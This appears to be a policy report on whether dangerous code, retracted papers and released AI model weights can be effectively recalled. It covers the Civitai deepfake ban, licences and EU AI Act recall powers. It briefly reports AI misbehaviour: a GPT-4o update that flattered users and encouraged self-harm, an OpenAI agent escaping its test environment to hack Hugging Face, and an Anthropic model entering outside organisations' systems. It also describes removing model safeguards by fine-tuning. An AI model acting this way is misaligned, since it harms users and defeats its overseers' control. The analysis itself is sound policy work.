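
Anthropic's motive for the takedown was commercial, so the case is a limited guide to recalling dangerous code. Claude Code was a popular product, and many programmers wanted to see how it worked. Most of them could look at the code without feeling they were doing anything wrong. Anthropic's rivals also stood to gain. Jin said that free credit from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had "greatly helped" with the rewrite. Fewer reputable programmers would want a program for attacking hospitals, and GitHub would have much stronger grounds for removing rewritten versions as well as copies.

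Anthropic's loss also differed from the harm that hazardous code causes, because Anthropic wanted to keep competitors from learning its design. Once their engineers had read the code, deleting it could not make them forget. Hazardous code does most of its damage when someone runs it, so making a working version harder to obtain could prevent harm even after experts had understood the design, provided that the people who meant harm could not rebuild it themselves.

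Hazardous code would probably be copied just as quickly, at least if it attracted wide attention. It could probably be rewritten too, since the technique works the same way whatever the program is for. Rewriting might even be easier, because a program that exploits a single security flaw can be far shorter than half a million lines. The main obstacle would then be getting a capable assistant to help.

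### Language models that repeat retracted papers

The content of withdrawn papers can also remain in language models trained on them. Gracia's study found thousands of retracted papers in one collection of training data but did not test whether models repeat them. Other researchers have tested this, mostly with papers whose findings were unreliable.

A team including Weikuan Gu at the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT, then using GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). By the end of 2026, GPT-4o was several generations old.

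MIT Technology Review used the same 21 papers in June 2025 to test four AI tools for finding and summarising research. Elicit referred to 5 of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, and none of them mentioned a retraction. Consensus then added data on retractions to its search engine, and in a repeat test that August it referred to only 5. There was no control group, but so large a drop within two months is hard to explain without the added data. A search tool takes its papers from a database, so its operator can exclude the retracted ones for every user at once.

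In a larger test, reported in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT to assess 217 studies that had been retracted or questioned, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

The subject and the model both affect the result. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with 93 retracted papers on stem cells, in which ChatGPT based its answers on retracted work 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question came from, so DeepSeek may have a low figure because it failed to find the papers, rather than because it recognised that they were retracted.

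For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine freely available tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. In some questions they requested an overview of the subject, and in others they asked directly whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. None of the three tools made specially for research did so for any paper. Consensus was one of those three, but they tested its July 2025 version, from before the improved result in August.

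Chatbots do not reliably identify retracted papers in a reference list. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 publications, 50 of them retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's papers that had not been retracted.

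Open-weight models are harder to correct because people can run them offline. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers and asked whether they had been retracted. All the retractions came at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The best model, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, recognised 18 percent of the retractions, and the worst, DeepSeek R1, recognised 12 percent. The models rarely called a sound paper retracted.

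The wording of the question may have made the models seem worse at identifying retracted papers than they were. The instructions were to answer from the title and abstract, and many models replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction, as if they had been asked to check only there. They still recognised retracted papers far more often than chance would explain, so their training data included some information about retractions.

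None of these tests involved a paper withdrawn as dangerous. A retraction label would not be enough for such a paper, and the operator of a hosted model would have to make the model refuse to explain the method. Copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded would retain whatever the model had learned from the paper.

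## Model weights that were withdrawn after release

Meta or Microsoft tried to withdraw the weights of LLaMA in 2023, WizardLM 2 in 2024, VibeVoice in 2025 and Mage-Flow in 2026, but copies survived each time. Many copies also survived when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted tens of thousands of models that depict real people. There is strong evidence that copies survive, but much less on whether withdrawing the models reduced their use or the harm people did with them.

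### Four models from Meta and Microsoft

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone leaked them. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people were soon sharing fine-tuned versions. Meta had never offered the weights openly, so it had no public download page to close. It is also hard to judge the long-term effect of takedowns from this case, because in July 2023 Meta published the weights of a better successor, Llama 2, which anyone who had failed to find LLaMA could download instead.

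WizardLM 2, a language model from Microsoft researchers, was officially available for only a few hours in April 2024. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* cites a report that the researchers had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face. Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* says it spread "like wildfire" after the deletion, but neither article gives a number of downloads. Skipping the test did not show that the model's output was toxic, so people with copies had little reason to stop using it.

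Microsoft withdrew only part of its VibeVoice release. The notice it posted on 5 September 2025, eleven days after the release, mentions the code but not the weights. According to a developer who repackages the models, Microsoft also took down the weights of the larger of its two VibeVoice-TTS models that day, but someone had uploaded a complete copy the day before. Microsoft's page still links to the smaller model's weights, although the company has disabled the online demonstration.

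The two models do much the same job. The repackager describes the larger one as marginally better at intonation and at keeping each speaker's voice consistent. The larger model can produce at most 45 minutes of speech at a time, half as much as the smaller one. Both can imitate a person's voice from a sample recording. So even if Microsoft had erased every copy of the larger model, someone could still have cloned a voice using the smaller one and code that other programmers had preserved.

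In December 2025 Microsoft released another speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, which has a fixed set of voices. The repackager notes that Microsoft does not publish the component needed to create new voices. This probably restricts voice cloning more than the September removal did for the earlier models, because nobody can keep a copy of a component that Microsoft never released.

The most recent case is Mage-Flow, a family of models that generate and edit images. Microsoft's *Mage* dates the release to 22 July 2026 and says the models are for research only. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reported that the official pages had gone, and a user who re-uploaded one of the models dates the removal to around 30 July. Neither gives a reason, and Microsoft does not appear to have published one. The company may have been worried about misuse, but it may equally have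 found a legal or technical problem, so Mage-Flow is weak evidence about models recalled because they are dangerous.

Mage-Flow is evidence of how easily a withdrawn model stays available. Compressed versions remained on Hugging Face, and the licence allowed people to share them. In November, an image-generation program's documentation still offered Mage-Flow as a download and through the program's cloud service. The user who re-uploaded one of the models promised to delete the copy if a rights holder asked. Hugging Face does not track downloads of that copy, so its page gives no idea of how many people have used it.

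People who lost Mage-Flow also had alternatives. *Mage-Flow* (2026), the paper that introduced the models, reports that they have only 4 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) but perform competitively against much larger open models. Microsoft's comparison includes open models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. Someone with enough computing power could therefore have switched to one of these larger models and got images of similar quality.

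Copies probably survive less often than the famous cases suggest. Journalists wrote about WizardLM 2 partly because people had saved it. Nobody would report on an obscure model that its developer withdrew before anyone downloaded it, and there may be many such recalls, since most models on Hugging Face attract no comments. But a dangerous and very capable model is unlikely to stay obscure for long.

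### Civitai's ban on models of real people

A much larger test came in May 2025, when Civitai banned models that reproduce real people's likenesses. Users had made many of them to create nonconsensual sexual images of women. Most of the banned models were adapters, small files that adjust a general image model so that it produces a particular face, style or subject.

Two studies measured the scale of this activity before the ban. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found over 34,000 models on Civitai labelled as celebrities, with a total of 14.9 million downloads. Users uploaded almost 2,400 new variants in December 2024. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 (15 percent) targeted real people.

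Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai had announced the ban in advance and waited a short time before deleting the models, which gave people time to save copies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) adds that Hugging Face was slow to respond, and that some copies stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

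These figures suggest that at least a tenth of the deleted models survived in public. The true share could be much higher, because 404 Media counted copies on only one site, and nobody can count those on private computers.

The share of models that survived also differs from the share of use that survived. If people saved the most popular models first, a tenth of the models could satisfy most of the former demand. But the copies were harder to find. Civitai had displayed these models openly and even had a leaderboard for people who made models of celebrities, whereas 404 Media found that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not turn up the copies. A curious newcomer might have given up, though people already in the groups sharing the copies would hardly have noticed the difference.

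### What the figure of 11.99 percent means

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, looked at a wider range of image models. They searched eight platforms for models that their makers advertised for uses the platforms prohibit or restrict, and had found 23,947 by the end of May 2026.

Not all of these are dangerous. Wang and colleagues included any model whose advertised use broke the rules of at least one of seven major platforms, so their total includes a good deal of legal pornography and 9,065 listings that infringe intellectual property, such as models of cartoon characters. It also includes 1,105 that put minors in sexual contexts and 935 that imitate real people. The researchers counted each version of a model and each copy on another platform separately. An AI classifier assigned the categories and was right on about 90 percent of a sample of 500 that two experts checked.

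One of the eight platforms, an archive that lists models stored elsewhere, had 8,318 of the 23,947 listings. Of those 8,318 models, 997 were no longer on their original platform but were still available through the archive. All 997 came from Civitai.

997 ÷ 8,318 = 11.99 percent

This is the share of the archive's listings whose originals had disappeared. The summary at the start of *Monet* puts it more loosely, saying that archiving kept "11.99% of Monets accessible after bans on their original platforms". ("Monets" is the paper's name for models made for prohibited uses.) A reader could take that to mean 11.99 percent of all the models in the survey, but 997 is only 4.2 percent of 23,947. A reader could also take it to mean that about 12 percent of banned models survive, which would require a different calculation:

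survival rate = banned models still available somewhere ÷ all banned models

Wang and colleagues do not report how many models of these kinds the platforms had banned, so the 11.99 percent figure does not show what share of them the archive preserved. That share would be about 91 percent if Civitai had removed 1,100 models and 5 percent if it had removed 20,000, but the figure would be 11.99 percent either way. The figure would also fall by half if the archive doubled in size by adding models that nobody had banned, even though it still held the same banned models.

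The survey lists 9,760 models, or 40.76 percent, as mirrored between platforms. But 8,318 of those are the archive's own listings, which are all copies by definition. The percentage therefore shows how much of the survey consists of copies, not the chance that someone will copy a given model.

The archive does not necessarily supply more people than Civitai does, although its listings average 23,023 downloads and Civitai's average 1,549. The archive takes its descriptions from other platforms, so its counts may include downloads made there, some of them before a ban. People may also be more likely to archive models that are already popular.

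The survey does show how quickly models can be copied. On 23 April 2025, a month before the ban on real people, Civitai tightened its general content rules. The next day, the archive added a batch of Civitai models that makes up about half of that month's listings across the eight platforms. Most of the originals probably stayed on Civitai, although Wang and colleagues call this a migration. Civitai was a source for 5,728 of the archive's listings, and only 997 of those had disappeared from Civitai by the time of the survey, so most of the copies were precautionary.

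The surviving copies depend on fairly few people. Wang and colleagues traced copied files for 2,099 of the archive's listings to a single large platform, where 424 accounts had uploaded 3,820 of the files. That platform could make the archive much less useful by removing them, until someone uploaded them again.

### Did the ban reduce use or harm?

These counts of surviving models don't measure whether people used them less. When Civitai announced its ban, 404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that it would "significantly hamper" the making of nonconsensual pornography, at least for a time. Kamachee and colleagues later cited this article as reporting that the ban had dealt the trade a major blow. The prediction was reasonable, since Civitai was the main source of such models, but it came before anyone could have measured the effect.

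Wang and colleagues have figures from before and after the April change in the rules. They counted 451 new models for prohibited uses on Civitai in April 2025 and 446 in May. These figures are weak evidence that stricter rules made no difference, because they cover every prohibited use and Civitai didn't announce its ban on real people until late May. They also appear to include only models that were still listed when the data was collected, so any that Civitai had already deleted would be missing from both months.

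Another comparison suggests that the ban removed many real-person models from public view. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted almost 2,400 new variants of such models on Civitai in one month of 2024, whereas the later survey found 935 across eight platforms and more than three years. The two studies searched differently, and the survey would have missed copies whose descriptions did not reveal their purpose, so the fall in supply could be much smaller than it looks. Still, the survey would very likely have found more if these models were as openly available as before.

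Even good download figures would not isolate the effect of the ban, because Civitai was changing in other ways at the same time. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported earlier rules that stopped people from earning money with content showing real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site lost its card payments in the week of the ban. Users could no longer use cards to buy memberships or the site currency they spent on generating images. A fall in traffic that month could therefore be due to the ban, the loss of card payments or both, on top of the usual decline in interest in older models.

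Many users also moved their models to another sharing site, which announced its own restrictions that July. Someone who counted visits only to Civitai would have mistaken this migration for a fall in use.

Total harm is an even worse measure of whether the ban worked. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 26,362 percent rise in photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025, reported by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of such abuse. A percentage that large implies a very small starting number. Video models were also improving rapidly in those years, so the rise doesn't show how many images people would have made if Civitai had kept its models of real people.

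Some people may have used other tools instead. In late December 2025, users of xAI's Grok made up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour with its image-editing feature, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. Grok is a hosted model, so these users did not need Civitai or a copy of any weights.

Wang and colleagues gave 34 harmful prompts to 170 of the specialised image models and to 18 of the general models underlying them. An AI judge scored the resulting images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their purpose, and the general models averaged 3.07. By this measure, people who lost a specialised model could still use a general one to make images that were nearly as harmful. But a general model would be a much worse substitute for someone who wanted pictures of a particular person whose face it had not learned.

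Deleting an adapter does not stop someone from making a new one, which by late 2022 needed only three to five photographs. But many people who would download an adapter with a click would not go to the trouble of making one. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that only 2,804 users had uploaded all the celebrity models on Civitai, and that one of them was responsible for 975 variants. Because this small group supplied a much larger one, removing its models could deter many casual users if the group did not start again elsewhere.

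Removal can also interrupt programs that fetch models automatically. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used a total of 216 of the models, and only six of the projects stored the model files themselves. If the files disappeared from their usual address, the other projects would presumably fail for new users until someone changed the code. Most of the projects had ordinary purposes such as generating images or training models, and they identified only 15 that were specifically for harmful services. This disruption would therefore reduce total use more than it reduced abuse.

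### Safer versions do not displace the old ones

A developer can try to draw users away with a safer model instead of relying on deletion. The history of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models from Stability AI, suggests that this does little to stop people who want what the safer model leaves out.

Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, on internet images, including pornography. It filtered out adult content before training version 2, which it released that November. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for models based on each generation. Users had tagged 37,075 of those based on version 1 as unsuitable for work, but only 186 of those based on version 2. For the next generation, SDXL, the figure was 19,015. Stability AI appears to have included adult images again when it trained SDXL.

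Kamachee and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering training data before release reduces misuse, though they acknowledge that technical changes or users' preferences may also have contributed. The same figures are discouraging for recall, because people who wanted to make pornography kept using version 1 after Stability AI had moved on from it.

In the same paper, Kamachee and colleagues object to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on new models are pointless once unsafe ones are in circulation. They reply that obstacles can reduce harm without preventing it completely. This is plausible, and it could apply to removing old models as well as to protecting new ones. But their best evidence, version 2 of Stable Diffusion, involves an ability the developer left out from the start. It does not show that taking away an ability people already have would work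 as well.

### Who can run a surviving copy

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights still needs a computer that can run it. The weights take up roughly this much memory, in bytes:

memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Users can reduce the memory a model needs by quantising it, or storing each parameter with fewer bits, though this usually lowers its quality somewhat. The table gives the approximate memory needed for the weights alone.

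| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mage-Flow | 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| VibeVoice, larger model | 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

In practice, a model needs more memory than this, because the computer must also hold its intermediate results and any other models it works with. The user who re-uploaded Mage-Flow gives its peak memory as 18 to 20 GB, partly because it relies on a separate language model to read the prompt. The developer who repackages the larger VibeVoice model says it needs about 8 GB when quantised to 4 bits. Some gaming graphics cards have that much memory, so hardware does little to limit the use of either model.

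An adapter does nothing without the general model it adjusts, and adapters made up 95 percent of the models that Wang and colleagues found. Among the models whose makers named the general model they had built on, about 79 percent used one of three families. In principle, making those families hard to get would keep newcomers from using thousands of adapters. But the families' many legitimate users would object, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed popular after its official removal, which suggests that copies would be easy to find.

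Kimi K3, at the other extreme, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as the next-largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fill 18 data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each. Someone could keep most of the weights in cheaper memory or on disk and wait much longer for answers, but most people who use a model this large presumably do so through a company that hosts it.

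If people use a model mostly through hosting companies, a recall could greatly reduce ordinary use even if no copies are erased. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of use goes through hosting companies, and the few companies that handle 80 percent of that hosted use drop the model. If a quarter of the affected users then find another host or run the model themselves, total use falls by 54 percent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75).

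Hosting companies may keep offering a model after its developer withdraws it. A cloud service still offered Mage-Flow more than three months after Microsoft removed it. Wang and colleagues even found 3,930 models for prohibited uses on offer from two hosting companies, whose customers could use them without downloading anything. The companies do not disclose how much people use these models, so outsiders cannot tell how much removing them would achieve.

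Losing Kimi K3 might not matter much to users, depending on why they wanted it. By scaling01's estimate, it was about five months behind the best American models in July 2026, so an ordinary customer could switch to one of those and get better answers. Someone who wanted an open-weight model, perhaps to strip out its safeguards, would have to use a somewhat weaker one until another developer caught up.

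Hardware requirements would least affect people who can afford to rent 18 or more processors and have the skill to set them up. A government would have both the money and the skill, and a criminal group planning a large cyberattack might too. Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer even when quantised, but a derivative might not be. A developer can train a much smaller model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of its abilities, and the result may run on a single graphics card. Recalling the large model would not remove the small one, which might be good enough for fraud even if it could not plan a difficult attack. Hardware requirements therefore limit misuse most when the harm requires the full model and the people who intend it have few resources.

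Removing a model from hosting companies would reduce its total number of users, but it would also make the most determined ones harder to watch, because they would run their own copies outside the host's monitoring.

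## Who can carry out a recall and whom it binds

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier one. Because GPT-4o ran on servers OpenAI controlled, the rollback applied to all users at once, whether or not they wanted it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this rollback with OpenAI's irreversible release of gpt-oss.

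Once other people hold the weights, a developer needs help from hosting platforms, companies that run the model for customers, or the law. Each can reach only some copies.

### Rolling back a hosted model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer can do if a hosted model turns out to be dangerous after release. The developer can block particular users or admit only approved ones. It can also cap the number of requests, remove abilities (by filtering malicious code out of the answers, for example) or forbid some uses. The last resort is shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it. OpenAI's rollback was a mild form of shutdown, because it removed one version and kept the service running on another.

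O'Brien and colleagues adapted the framework's four stages from the way security teams respond to computer break-ins. In the first stage, preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds for action, decides who may order it, and arranges fallbacks for customers who depend on the model. In the second, it monitors the model's behaviour and use through its own records and outside sources such as news reports. In the third, it restricts the model and informs customers and the authorities. In the fourth, it repairs the model, restores the service and looks for the cause.

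In the GPT-4o case, outsiders brought the problem to light, and only after release, which is why the monitoring stage cannot rely on the developer's own records. OpenAI could remove the bad version without cutting anyone off because it still had a usable earlier one. But a rollback only affects future answers. Anyone who had already acted on the withdrawn version's advice, or saved code it had written, still had the results.

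Shutting a model down completely is harder on customers. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, a science model, after three days, before many other products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to pull models that businesses have built on, especially if customers would move to a less careful competitor. They recommend that developers use contracts to warn customers of possible restrictions on the model, and suggest that regulation or industry standards could make shutdown less costly for the first company to do it.

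All of this depends on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models, for which they consider such restrictions "largely unenforceable", and they warn developers to be careful with partners who hold copies of the weights. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, someone leaks the weights of a capable model, and people use it to devise attacks on the safeguards of a better, hosted model. The hosted model's developer cannot patch the holes fast enough and has to shut it down, while the leaked model stays in circulation.

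### Platforms and companies that run models

A hosting platform can take down material without the uploader's consent. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded the result, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. According to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), the platform had no content policy that covered the case. Three days later its chief executive offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people try it or run it with a click. The staff eventually decided to block all access.

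The first offer, like a partial recall, would have kept the model available to people with some technical skill while making access harder for everyone else. The full block covered only Hugging Face. Kilcher had made GPT-4chan from a published model and a published dataset, so another programmer could have used both to make a similar model and post it elsewhere.

Platforms can also "gate" a model by requiring users to request access or accept conditions before downloading it. Gorwa and Veale count this among the industry's main methods, along with licences and automated moderation. Gating a model that many people have already downloaded affects only later users. Platforms have mostly made these rules themselves. When Gorwa and Veale wrote, model-sharing sites fell between the laws on social media and the laws on AI.

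A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can stop offering it to all of them at once. But the original developer can force the company to do so only through a contract or the model's licence.

### Licences and copyright notices

Many developers give up that leverage when they release a model. The MIT licence, which Microsoft used for VibeVoice, lets anyone use, copy, change, share and sell the material as long as they keep the licence text with it. It has no clause that lets the developer end the permission later. The Apache licence, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, describes its permission as irrevocable. A developer can stop offering a model released on such terms, but the licence still allows people to keep their copies and post new ones, so the developer may have no legal ground to demand that they stop.

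A copyright owner might be able to revoke an MIT licence because nobody paid for it, but that argument would be hard to win against a company that had built a product in reliance on the licence. To sue everyone who has a copy, the owner would also need to know who they are.

Stricter licences give the developer more terms to enforce. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibit military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Llama 2. Meta could object, but it had no practical way to make the researchers delete the model. A licence could also end permission when the developer announces a recall. Every later use would then be a breach, which would matter to a company with lawyers but not to a fraudster.

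Copyright owners usually enforce a licence by sending a copyright notice to the platform hosting the material. Under the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform avoids liability for its users' infringements if, among other conditions, it removes material promptly after a valid notice. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform then normally restores the material within 14 working days unless the copyright owner goes to court. An uploader who holds an MIT licence would have strong grounds for a counter-notice, but someone who posted leaked weights or code would have weak ones, which helps to explain why Anthropic's notices about Claude Code worked so quickly on GitHub.

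Even a valid copyright takedown notice works only on platforms that cooperate. A site in a country with weak enforcement may ignore it, and it does not remove copies on private computers. Whether copyright covers model weights at all is unsettled, because copyright generally protects what human authors create and a training program produces the weights automatically. A notice also has to allege infringement, so a developer whose real complaint is that a model is dangerous may have no infringement to allege.

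### The European Union's recall power

At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous AI models from the market. The European Union has since put such a power into law.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a recall as any measure aimed at returning an AI system that deployers already have to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. It defines a withdrawal as any measure aimed at preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Because both definitions depend only on a measure's aim, a provider could carry out a recall in the legal sense and still leave most copies running.

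The definition of recall is also limited to systems that have reached "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist with a downloaded model. Both definitions concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but the power to order a recall concerns the general-purpose models underneath them. The Act doesn't define the recall of a model, so lawyers would have to apply the definition for systems by analogy.

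*Article 93* allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk identified by an official evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

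The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum fine for Alphabet would exceed 9 billion euros. The threat is much weaker against a small developer with no revenue or assets in Europe.

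The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, but they don't yet apply fully to older models. Providers of models marketed before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. These older models include many widely copied open-weight ones.

So far the Commission has requested information from providers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) to more than 30 providers (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen thought this was the first time the Commission had mentioned recall in connection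 with particular incidents.

In October the AI Office reportedly sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers doubt whether the EU AI Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

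*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission had asked both companies for further details, and campaigners had written to European leaders urging them to use the full range of powers, up to removal from the market. There is no sign that the Commission has yet asked anyone to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such a request would be easiest to obey in cases like these, because OpenAI and Anthropic could themselves switch off their hosted models for European customers.

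### An EU request against a model copied abroad

An open-weight model would be much harder to recall. Suppose a developer outside the EU publishes the weights of a powerful model under the MIT licence, people all over the world download them, and the European Commission then asks for a recall. The Commission says its rules apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The table sets out what the developer could do for each group of users, and what would probably be left.

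| Who has or wants the model | What the developer could do | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| New users of the official page | Close the page, or block visitors from the EU | Downloads from mirrors |
| Companies in the EU that run the model for customers | Ask them to stop | Services of companies that refuse |
| People in the EU with their own copies | Publish a request to delete them | Most private use |
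| People outside the EU with copies | Publish the same request | Nearly all use, and copies that can re-enter the EU |

The Commission's request has limited reach because it is addressed to the provider, and the provider of an MIT-licensed model has already given away any right to control the copies. The request does not itself bind a company that merely runs the model, a platform that hosts a mirror or a person who has saved the file. Someone who fine-tunes the model and publishes the result might count as the provider of a new model, but the Commission would have to send each such provider a separate request. National authorities could act against products built on the model, one product at a time.

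Other institutions might follow the recall without being bound by it. Large cloud companies have many European customers and would be reluctant to sell a model that the Commission had publicly called dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of the model's use is in the EU and that companies responsible for 80 percent of that use drop it. If nobody switches to another source, use falls by 80 percent in the EU but by only 16 percent worldwide (0.2 × 0.8).

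The relevant percentage depends on the danger. The fall within the EU is the right measure if the worry is that European employers will use the model to make unfair decisions about staff. But if the worry is an attack on a European hospital's computers, the attacker can be anywhere and is especially unlikely to rent the model from a company that obeys the Commission.

Unlike the American sanctions on Tornado Cash, a request to a provider does not by itself make it illegal to use the recalled material. A law that banned keeping or running a copy, at least for companies, would give a recall some force against holders with something to lose. It would also turn many researchers and hobbyists into offenders for keeping a file they had downloaded legally.

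### Export rules exempt what is already public

Governments can also restrict the transfer of technology to other countries, but export rules tend to stop applying once something is published, which is when a recall would begin. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled the export of model weights for the first time. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and exempted any model whose weights had been published. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, on the reasoning that nobody would divert a closed model if a better one was freely available. More closed models would therefore have become exempt as open ones improved.

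The department said the economic and social benefits of publishing weights currently outweighed the risks. In May 2025 it announced that it was rescinding the rule, so the exemption was barely tested.

China's commerce ministry proposed a similar exception in its October 2026 draft controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and promises simplified licensing for open-source exports.

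These exemptions make sense for an export rule. An official can refuse a licence to ship a product to a particular buyer, but has no licence to refuse when the buyer can simply download it. In the United States, a ban on publishing weights might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, which some courts have extended to computer code. Export law can therefore stop or delay a first release, but it is almost no help in recalling a model afterwards. It may even encourage publication, since a developer who publishes the weights avoids a control that would apply if they stayed private.

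### Registration and contracts

Because the developer has so little power after release, most of what could help a recall has to be in place beforehand. The simplest measure is to record who downloads the file. Much like a carmaker with a list of owners, the developer can then tell these people about a recall, ask them to confirm that they have deleted the file, and refuse later versions to anyone who does not answer.

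A registration list covers only the people who got the material directly from its publisher, so Meta's list of approved researchers did not show who else had LLaMA after it leaked. People can also register under false names, and those with bad intentions have the most reason to do so. Registration still makes casual misusers hesitate, and it makes it possible to warn honest users, who would often miss a notice on the download page.

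A contract can also require the holder to keep the weights secure, not to pass them on, and to delete them when told to. A university or company that signs has a reason to comply, because it risks its money and reputation if it doesn't. But the contract doesn't bind someone who receives a leaked copy, because they never signed it. If the developer marks each copy differently, it can find out who leaked one. That should make holders more careful, but it doesn't bring the leaked copy back. Many developers would also reject these conditions because the purpose of an open release is to let people use and share a model without asking.

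### Tracing copies and derivatives

Platforms cannot remove derivatives of a recalled model unless they can recognise them. Identical copies are easy to find, but a fine-tuned or compressed version has different weights, and its uploader may have renamed it.

One approach is to watermark the weights by building in a hidden pattern or a distinctive response that identifies the model. *Open Technical Problems* notes that quantising, fine-tuning, pruning or merging a model can make current watermarks in its output undetectable. Some marks in the weights themselves last longer, but they remain vulnerable to a determined attacker who combines several changes, or to distillation (training a new model on the old one's answers).

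Even without a mark, statistical tests can help determine whether two sets of weights were trained independently. Testing one pair takes little compute, but mapping the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, which is beyond current methods. A recall needs far fewer, because the platform only has to compare each upload with the recalled model. Tracing is therefore more promising for recalls, though existing tests struggle with models merged from several parents and with people who deliberately disguise a model's origin. Platforms would also have to allow for false matches.

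### Weights that resist misuse

The most ambitious idea is to release weights that are hard to misuse. This would reduce the need for a recall, though it would not bring back any copies. Users can fine-tune away a model's refusals, so researchers have looked for training methods whose effects survive fine-tuning.

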